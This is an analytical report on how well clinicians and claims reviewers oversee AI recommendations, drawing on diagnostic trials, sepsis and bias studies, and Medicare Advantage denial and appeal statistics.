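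*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians' accuracy without AI, with a standard model and with deliberately biased models. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed online cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, lowered it by about 11 points. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals did much better than their own baseline with correct AI advice and worse with incorrect advice.

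In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues showed 265 physicians chest X-rays with written advice, telling some that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an expert colleague. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, so automation bias may not depend mainly on people believing that the advice comes from a machine. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, but it still misled them. Reviewers who say they are sceptical of the software may therefore still be misled by it.

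People can also give good advice too little weight. According to a report on the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar's team tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays with a model that outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Seeing the model's output did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they discounted it too heavily. The effect varied widely between doctors, and AI assistance could help some and harm others.

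### Doctors with language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it, so those who had it left much of its help unused. In a later trial on treatment decisions, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer.

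In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) suspected that the problem was how doctors used the model. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its answers with the doctor's, and criticise both. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the model's analysis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it before scored 85% and those who saw it after scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it.

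This result is better than the earlier one, but the comparison with conventional resources is weaker than one would expect from a randomized trial. The 75% figure comes from answers that doctors in the second group gave before they saw the model's analysis, so their gain is a before-and-after change in the same people, who also had a second look at the case. The participants also had more experience with language models than those in the 2024 trial, so it is hard to attribute all of the improvement to the new workflow.

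Everett and colleagues also looked at the parts of the score that would affect a patient most, the final diagnosis and the next steps. After seeing the model's analysis, doctors improved on these in 52 cases and got worse in 12. The 12 declines matter because nobody had planted any errors. In an hour of ordinary use, the tool led some of the volunteers, who mostly liked it, to give up better answers.

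Other studies also found that people using AI can do worse than the AI alone. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 2,250 treatment plans from 250 physicians by how many of an expert panel's requirements each plan met. Plans averaged 53 points out of 100 without help, 61 with a searchable reference and 66 with the AI system. On the same cases, the system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it. Several of the researchers worked for a company involved in the system, and the score measures what a plan mentions, not how patients fare. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, likewise found that a person with AI did not always beat the AI alone, though the evidence was very uncertain.

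*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors catch a language model's mistakes. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

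Doctors given the error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice. It does show that doctors were still quite vulnerable to faulty advice after 20 hours of training, even though looking at the recommendations was optional.

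### A trial with patients

A doctor gets all the relevant facts in a written case but has to question and examine a real patient. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model in 16 clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The software checked what the officer typed into the record and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant that the model had flagged something in the record as incorrect or harmful, but the officer could ignore the signal.

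The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, so the result is compatible with no benefit. Adjustment may have reversed the direction of the difference partly because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) notes that a study might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare outcomes such as hospitalisation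 or death.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher when officers had the tool. But antibiotic and malaria prescribing did not differ detectably between the groups, so officers with the tool may have kept better records without treating patients differently.

The most informative evidence on human review comes from a sample of 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of those responses were to alerts rated neutral or poor, so at least 634 were to advice the experts had rated as sound. The experts saw only the records, and an officer may have had a good reason that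 she did not write down. Still, the figures suggest that these officers were much more likely to dismiss good advice than to follow bad advice.

The reverse happened to the Pakistani doctors, and timing may explain some of the difference. The Kenyan officers had already entered a diagnosis or treatment when the alert prompted them to reconsider, whereas the Pakistani doctors could read a recommendation before forming an opinion.

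### Whether an explanation helps

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a model's faulty reasoning by showing some of them saliency maps of the X-rays. When the model was biased, the maps often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians. Their accuracy was still about 9 percentage points lower than without AI, compared with 11 points lower for clinicians who saw the model's output without the maps, a difference that could be due to chance.

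Written explanations may work better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that compared several formats in radiology. Doctors who received the model's step-by-step reasoning were about 7 percentage points more accurate than those who received only its answer. A doctor can compare a written argument with the case more easily than a coloured patch on an X-ray. But language models can easily write equally fluent arguments for wrong answers, and if those also persuade doctors, the explanations help less than they seem to.

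Outside medicine, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more willing to accept a model's advice, whether it was right or wrong, without making them more accurate overall. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and that explanations made no significant difference.

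A reviewer given a bad explanation has to notice that it is bad and then work out the right answer without the recommendation. The Jabbour images gave reviewers at most a hint that the explanation was bad, and no help in working out the right answer. A medical director would probably find an explanation that points to a specific entry in the therapy notes more useful than a list of influential inputs, because she can look the entry up.

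### One thousand recommendations

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, and replaces each rejected recommendation with its opposite. She corrects 30 errors but introduces 18 new ones among the 900 right recommendations, so the number of errors falls only from 100 to 88.

If N is the number of recommendations, p the share that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones she rejects and f the share of right ones she rejects, the errors that remain are

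N × [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f]

She overrides 48 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 4.8%. An outsider could not tell from that figure alone whether she was careful, because someone who rejected 48 recommendations at random would have the same rate. That person would reject about 5 wrong recommendations and 43 right ones, and errors would rise to 138.

The same reviewer also becomes less useful as the software improves. If only 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, she corrects 15 and wrongly changes 19 correct ones, which raises the number of errors from 50 to 54. At these rates, she adds more errors than she removes once fewer than 6.25% of recommendations are wrong. Similarly, in a JAMA article of August 2026, summarised by epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues think AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians who control it, at least for some cognitive tasks.

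However, counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to deny nursing home coverage, and 100 are wrong because the patients should have been covered. The reviewer reduces the number of wrongly refused patients from 100 to 70, but the insurer also pays for 18 stays it could properly have refused. At $16,000 each, those stays cost $288,000. Someone who cares mainly about the patients will still want her to review the recommendations. Removing a reviewer because total accuracy would rise treats a wrongful refusal as no worse than an unnecessary payment.

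### Attempts to improve the review

Researchers have tried asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues did this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it.

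Judging first may not help, because the reviewer may also reject more recommendations that are right. If judging first doubled the share of wrong recommendations she rejects, from 30% to 60%, the 100 errors would fall to 58. If it also raised the share of right ones she rejects from 2% to 8%, there would be 112 errors, more than with no reviewer.

Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders. Their trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points but could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 9 points higher. That is unsurprising when the model usually outperforms the doctor, and it is weak evidence about cases where the model is wrong. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026)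 also reports gains with both orders, but five junior specialists used one and residents used the other, so the two are hard to compare.

When reviewers judge a case first, their answers can also influence the model. The doctors in Everett's study pasted their own answers into the system, which had instructions to ignore them until it had finished its own analysis. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's "independent" list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not seen a doctor's answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence in simulations with 21 versions of eight models, and notes that the influence can improve the advice as well as damage it. A department that wants two independent opinions should therefore store the reviewer's first answer where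 the model cannot read it.

Warnings and signs of uncertainty are meant to direct reviewers' attention to the cases that need it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

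This is one of the more promising results, but the traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so it in effect gave doctors a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. Models from different companies would probably detect an error that a researcher had inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they might miss an error they would all make, such as relying on an old note in the file, and the light would then be green. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

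Another approach is to withhold the output unless the reviewer needs it. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases in which it is confident, sending the rest to doctors, and showing them AI advice only when they are unsure. His team had found that AI helped most when the doctor was uncertain and the model was confident, and that uncertain recommendations did harm. However, a doctor who is confident and wrong would receive no help. In coverage decisions, this approach would also mean that nobody reviews a denial the system is confident about.

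Buçinca and colleagues tested milder forms of withholding AI advice on 199 lay people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw advice and an explanation immediately, but they still accepted some, and they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

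Even willing reviewers get tired of checking output that is mostly right. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes and concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure how many errors each approach caught, so the participants' preference is a reason to test selective checking but does not show that it works.

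### Repeated exposure

Most of these trials last about an hour, but a medical director may use the same tool for years, and her behaviour can change as she gets used to it. She may stop checking its recommendations after it is right 50 times in a row, or ignore them for months if it makes an obvious mistake on her first day.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that an experiment could measure at a given point. Suppose, to use invented figures, that researchers measure accuracy on each reviewer's 500th case:

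| Reviewer's history | Accuracy on case 500 |
|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | 75% |
| Uses it for the first time | 85% |
| Has used it on every case | 78% |
| Used it until now, but has lost access | 70% |

The immediate effect is the gain from first use, 85 − 75 = 10 points. The habituation effect is the change with long use, 78 − 85 = −7 points. Their sum is the global effect of having the tool all along, 78 − 75 = 3 points. The skilling effect is the change that earlier use causes in someone's unaided work, 70 − 75 = −5 points.

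A short trial mostly measures the 10-point gain, but the organisation will eventually gain only 3 points. Switching the tool on and off at random for the same reviewers causes a different problem, because their unaided cases no longer represent people who have never used it. If occasional use changed their habits as much as constant use, the experiment would compare 78% with the tool to 70% without it and report a gain of 8 points, mainly because using the tool had made reviewers worse at working without it.

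Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes. They propose a design in which some participants always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. Their method assumes that the software stays the same and makes one recommendation per decision, so it does not fit every language model, though the same problem arises with them.

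The Kenyan trial avoided the worst of this by keeping each officer in one condition for the whole trial, which lasted almost three months. But *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes another study of the tool at Penda's clinics, covering 39,849 visits. If some officers in the control group had used the tool before the trial, they may have carried over what they learned, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

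Because of habituation, the planted-error trials may also understate the share of errors that reviewers miss when software is rarely wrong. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists only ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made almost a third of the rest wrong. A reviewer whose software errs once in 100 cases has more reason to trust it and less practice at catching mistakes, although she would face fewer of them.

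### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

A reviewer may also consider what will happen to her if she wrongly overrules the software. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI and harmed a patient. They varied whether the AI recommended standard or unusual treatment, and whether the doctor followed it. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, rejecting its advice and giving standard treatment did not protect her in the same way.

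*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. In the lung cancer case, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to reduce the share who sided with the patient.

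These participants read short summaries alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and must reach a verdict together. Still, a doctor who expects to be judged this way has a reason to order another scan whenever the AI raises an alarm, even if she thinks the alarm is false. She runs less risk if she makes a mistake by agreeing with the AI than if she makes the same mistake against its advice. An organisation that wants her independent judgment is therefore asking her to take a personal risk.

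The incentive for a medical director is less clear. Neither experiment involved an insurer, and a patient who sues over a denial will usually complain that somebody followed the software, not that somebody overruled it. So a juror might well judge the director more harshly for accepting a forecast of 16.6 days than for ignoring it. Her employer's reaction could matter more to her than a jury's, and neither experiment tested how employers react.

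### Claims reviewers and underwriters

None of these experiments tested medical directors considering a recommended denial, or underwriters, the employees who decide whether and on what terms to insure an applicant. Published experiments on either group seem to be scarce. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer, because its participants made decisions about strangers from files. The researchers asked 48 lay people to grant or deny parole unaided, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. The charts reduced ethnic and sex bias compared with unaided decisions, but only slightly compared with the AI recommendations alone, which the researchers had deliberately balanced. The bias figures in the charts were randomly generated, so the experiment tested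 how people react to a warning about bias but could not test whether an accurate warning helps them find a biased recommendation.

The tendency to accept wrong advice probably carries over to claims. It appears in doctors of different specialties and in lay people, whether the advice comes from software or from humans, and nothing about an insurance file seems likely to prevent it. Some conditions in claims work could make it worse. Everett's doctors spent more than ten minutes on a written case, longer than someone working through a queue can usually spend. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when output is harder to verify. Both conditions would apply to a medical director reviewing a 300-page file outside her specialty.

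The size of the effect does not carry over to medical directors' reviews of nursing home claims. The researchers knew the correct diagnosis in these experiments, but two competent physicians can disagree about whether a patient needs daily skilled care. Patients and providers also appeal few nursing home denials, so a medical director would never learn whether most of hers were mistaken. If software approves the clear cases, she sees only proposed denials. The trials mixed right and wrong answers of many kinds, but did not test how a person's judgment changes after months of files with the same recommendation.

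An insurer could test whether its software influences its medical directors by using closed cases that a panel of independent physicians has already judged. It would randomly give some directors the case file with the software's recommendation and others the file alone, then compare how often each group denied coverage that the panel would have approved. If the directors who saw a recommendation to deny did so much more often, the insurer would know that the software was influencing their decisions.

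## What data from tools in use show

In an experiment, researchers know which recommendations are wrong because they planted the errors. When a hospital or insurer uses a tool, someone has to search ordinary records for its mistakes, and the people who work with it every day are often poorly placed to notice them.

### A sepsis model and the patients it missed

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first Epic Sepsis Model when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They used the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital to determine which patients had developed sepsis, then compared this with the model's scores. They used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

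| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the hospital stays that set off an alert involved no sepsis. It gave a higher score 63% of the time to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, where guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, higher than the Michigan result.

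A nurse who uses the tool sees its false alarms but not the cases it misses. If the tool gives no alert and a doctor notices the sepsis herself, nothing on her screen suggests that the tool has failed. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the Michigan hospital switched the model off in April 2020, when the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms. To count the missed cases, though, someone had to go through all the patients and decide who had sepsis without relying on the model's score.

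Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already acted. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the model on Michigan patients again in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they suspect a serious infection, so the model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected one.

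Epic objected that the model had not been tuned to the hospital's patients before the 2021 study tested it. The objection is reasonable, and the second version, which hospitals can tune locally, did better in all four health systems that compared it with the first. But to tune a model, a hospital has to test it on its own patients to find out how much tuning it needs.

### A score that accurately predicted the wrong thing

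A hospital can test a model's accuracy on its own patients and still miss a serious fault if the model predicts the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied a commercial score that helped a large hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker people cost more.

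The score did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores, and in that group Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

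Doctors made the final decision about who joined the programme, and they knew things about their patients that the score left out. They corrected a small part of the bias, much less than a model trained to predict health would have. A doctor considering one patient couldn't see that an equally sick patient of another race had a higher score. A list of the inputs behind each score wouldn't have helped her either, because the inputs were reasonable for predicting cost.

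The researchers told the manufacturer, which found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. It reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score. The bias was easy to reduce once somebody had compared the scores with a measure of illness.

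### Polish colonoscopies

Tests of a model's scores also don't measure how the tool affects its users. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied this at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The centres used the software for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations in the three months before its introduction with unaided ones in the three months after.

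Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate in unaided colonoscopies was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the software caused the fall, this is an example of what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, the change that using a tool causes in a person's unaided work.

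Critics have pointed out many other possible causes. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and after the software arrived, doctors may have used it on different kinds of patients from those they examined unaided. The computer scientist Venet Osmani noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed.

The examinations with AI also give a reason to doubt that AI harmed the doctors' skills. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier, whereas randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection. Either three months of occasional use had harmed the doctors' skills more than the software could make up for, or the later patients or working conditions were different. The second explanation seems at least as likely. The study doesn't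 establish that AI made these doctors worse, but it is a good reason to run a longer experiment in which some doctors never use the software.

### How many hospitals check

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The federal health technology office reported higher rates for 2024, when 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. That year, 79% did some evaluation after putting it into use.

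Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital could answer yes without having checked most of its models. The percentages also don't show what each hospital tested its models against. A hospital that tested the care-management score against patients' later costs would have found it accurate and recorded a successful evaluation.

### Denials of care after a hospital stay

Researchers could check the sepsis model against medical records, which show, at least roughly, who developed sepsis. An insurer's records don't show which denials were wrong, so most evidence on claims consists of counts of denials, appeals and successful appeals.

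*Refusal of recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used internal documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied requests for post-acute care (care in a nursing facility or specialised hospital after a hospital stay) about three times as often as requests overall. Humana denied them more than 16 times as often. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of its review.

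The staff concluded that the insurers were deliberately targeting an expensive kind of care, according to the summary in Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. UnitedHealth replied that the report mischaracterised its practices. The timing makes automation a plausible cause of the rising denials, but the company could also have tightened its criteria or changed who did the reviews. The staff also found that a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed in 2022 how to use machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct doubtful denials early, or to deny care to people who were unlikely to appeal.

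The health department's inspector general published newer figures in June 2026. They cover requests in June 2024 to 19 companies, which between them insured about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). KFF compares the three types of care:

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
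|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Insurers defended most of their denials of the two expensive kinds of care and almost none of their denials of nursing facility care. Their first decisions about nursing facilities may have been unusually poor, but insurers also have more to gain by fighting appeals over long-term care hospital stays, which cost traditional Medicare $43,000 on average, compared with $16,000 for nursing facility stays.

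Insurers also differed greatly in the share of appealed rehabilitation denials they reversed, which ranged from 14% at one company to 86% at another in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The inspector general asked CMS to find out why and to start collecting data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with these recommendations.

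For rehabilitation hospitals, even the standard for a correct coverage decision is in dispute. In an earlier nationwide audit, the inspector general found that 84% of the money examined had paid for care that did not meet Medicare's requirements. *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Documentation* (May 2026), from the same office, attributes disagreements about coverage to the rules themselves. If an insurer denies half of all rehabilitation requests, it might be refusing needed care, or hospitals might be requesting care that many patients don't qualify for.

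### The national counts

Across all services, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.7% of requests in 2024. According to KFF, patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

A denial rate depends heavily on which services need approval. UnitedHealth had the highest rate in KFF's comparison, 12.8%, and Elevance the lowest, 4.2%. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth only one. Multiplying the two figures gives about 13 denials per 100 members at both companies. If an insurer stops requiring approval for services that it nearly always approves, its denial rate goes up even though it denies the same care.

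A federal rule now requires insurers to publish their prior authorisation figures each year, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* analyses the first set, for 2025. According to the summary in Word & Brown's *Insurer Prior Authorization Denial Rates Top 18%* (2026), the largest insurers denied 12% of requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care (the privately run part of the public programme for people with low incomes) and 18% in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Insurers reversed two-thirds of the appealed Medicare Advantage denials and 47% of the appealed Medicaid denials.

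Medicare Advantage denial rates of 7.7% for 2024 and 12% for 2025 don't show that denials rose, because the two figures cover different sets of requests. The 2024 figure includes all the determinations that insurers report to CMS, while the 2025 figure comes from selected large insurers' websites and covers only standard, non-urgent requests. Becker's *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates* notes that insurers don't have to break the figures down by service or give their reasons for denial. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) reports that Elevance and CVS's Aetna unit did not publish the underlying numbers for some markets.

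### What an overturn rate can show

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that an insurer reverses, but news reports and lawsuits often treat it as the share of all decisions that were wrong. Suppose patients appeal 12% of denials and insurers reverse 80% of the denials appealed, which is close to the 2024 figures. Out of 1,000 denials, patients appeal 120. The insurer reverses 96 and upholds 24, and nobody looks again at the other 880.

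Suppose also that every reversal corrects an error and every upheld denial was right. Then 96 of the 1,000 denials were wrong if all 880 unappealed denials were right, and 976 were wrong if all 880 were wrong. The share of wrong denials is therefore between 9.6% and 97.6%.

With a for the share of denials that patients appeal, r for the share of appeals that succeed, and u for the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, the overall error rate is

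a × r + (1 − a) × u

Appeals data can be used to measure a and r but not u. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which could make u lower than r, but some of them are too ill to appeal, don't know that they can, or have a doctor without the staff to help them.

Only a review of a random sample of the unappealed denials would narrow the range much. If independent physicians reviewed 400 of them and found 80 wrong, u would be about 20%, and the overall error rate would be 9.6% + 17.6%, or about 27%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate would probably lie between 24% and 31%. Without such a sample, even a large change in the overturn rate provides little information about the overall error rate. If insurers had reversed every appeal, the lower limit would have risen only from 9.6% to 12%. An insurer could also lower its overturn rate by rejecting more good appeals.

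The inspector general's office did a similar review for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), using a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Its physicians found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If that share also applied to the 4.1 million denials of 2024, insurers would have wrongly refused about 530,000 requests. The 13% figure is much nearer the bottom of the range than the 80% overturn rate would suggest. However, the sample is now old, and because it covered every kind of service, the share for nursing facilities could be quite different.

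### Why insurers reverse themselves

Insurers say that many reversals don't correct a mistake, because the doctor sent the necessary documents only after the denial. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, complained that the inspector general had ignored missing documentation and other administrative reasons, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. An executive at Duly Health and Care, a large medical group in Illinois, gave this some support, telling the Los Angeles Times that about 60% of the group's successful appeals concerned administrative errors such as missing records or confusion about what the insurer required.

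If that were true everywhere, only 38 of the 96 reversals in the example would correct a clinical misjudgment, and the lower limit would drop to 3.8%. But the insurer can still be at fault when a reversal follows late documents. In the 2022 sample, insurers denied some requests for lack of documentation even though the inspector general's physicians thought the records already in the file were sufficient. If a person or program overlooks a therapy note on page 212, the case can be recorded as "missing documentation", which makes the reversal look like the doctor's fault.

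The reason matters to anyone trying to reduce wrongful denials, because a clearer request form would help if doctors are leaving out documents but not if reviewers are misreading them. The patient waits in either case, and one who needs a nursing facility may spend the extra days in a hospital bed. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge the patient for each day.

### Why the counts can't isolate AI

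NaviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth whose forecasting tool is now the subject of litigation, processed half of the nursing facility requests in the inspector general's data. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal, according to HHS OIG. In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, treats the 97% as a measure of how often algorithms get the decision wrong.

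That inference has several problems. The 97% covers only appealed denials. The requests were for admission to a nursing facility, whereas the disputed tool is known mainly for estimating how long a patient will stay, and the report doesn't show which decisions involved software. Insurers also overturned almost as large a share of the other reviewers' appealed denials. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, so it must have issued a little under 60% of all the denials. If patients appealed both kinds equally often, insurers must have overturned about 92% of the other reviewers' appealed denials to produce the overall rate of 95%. An algorithm might explain some of the difference between 97% and 92%, but something else must explain why the other reviewers' rate was so high.

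Reviewers and older systems were making mistakes before the current tools arrived. In a 2018 report, the inspector general found that Medicare Advantage insurers had reversed about 75% of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016. For the 2022 report, the inspector general also sampled denied claims for care that patients had already received and found that 18% met the rules for payment. Most of these errors happened because someone overlooked something during a manual review or programmed the claims system incorrectly.

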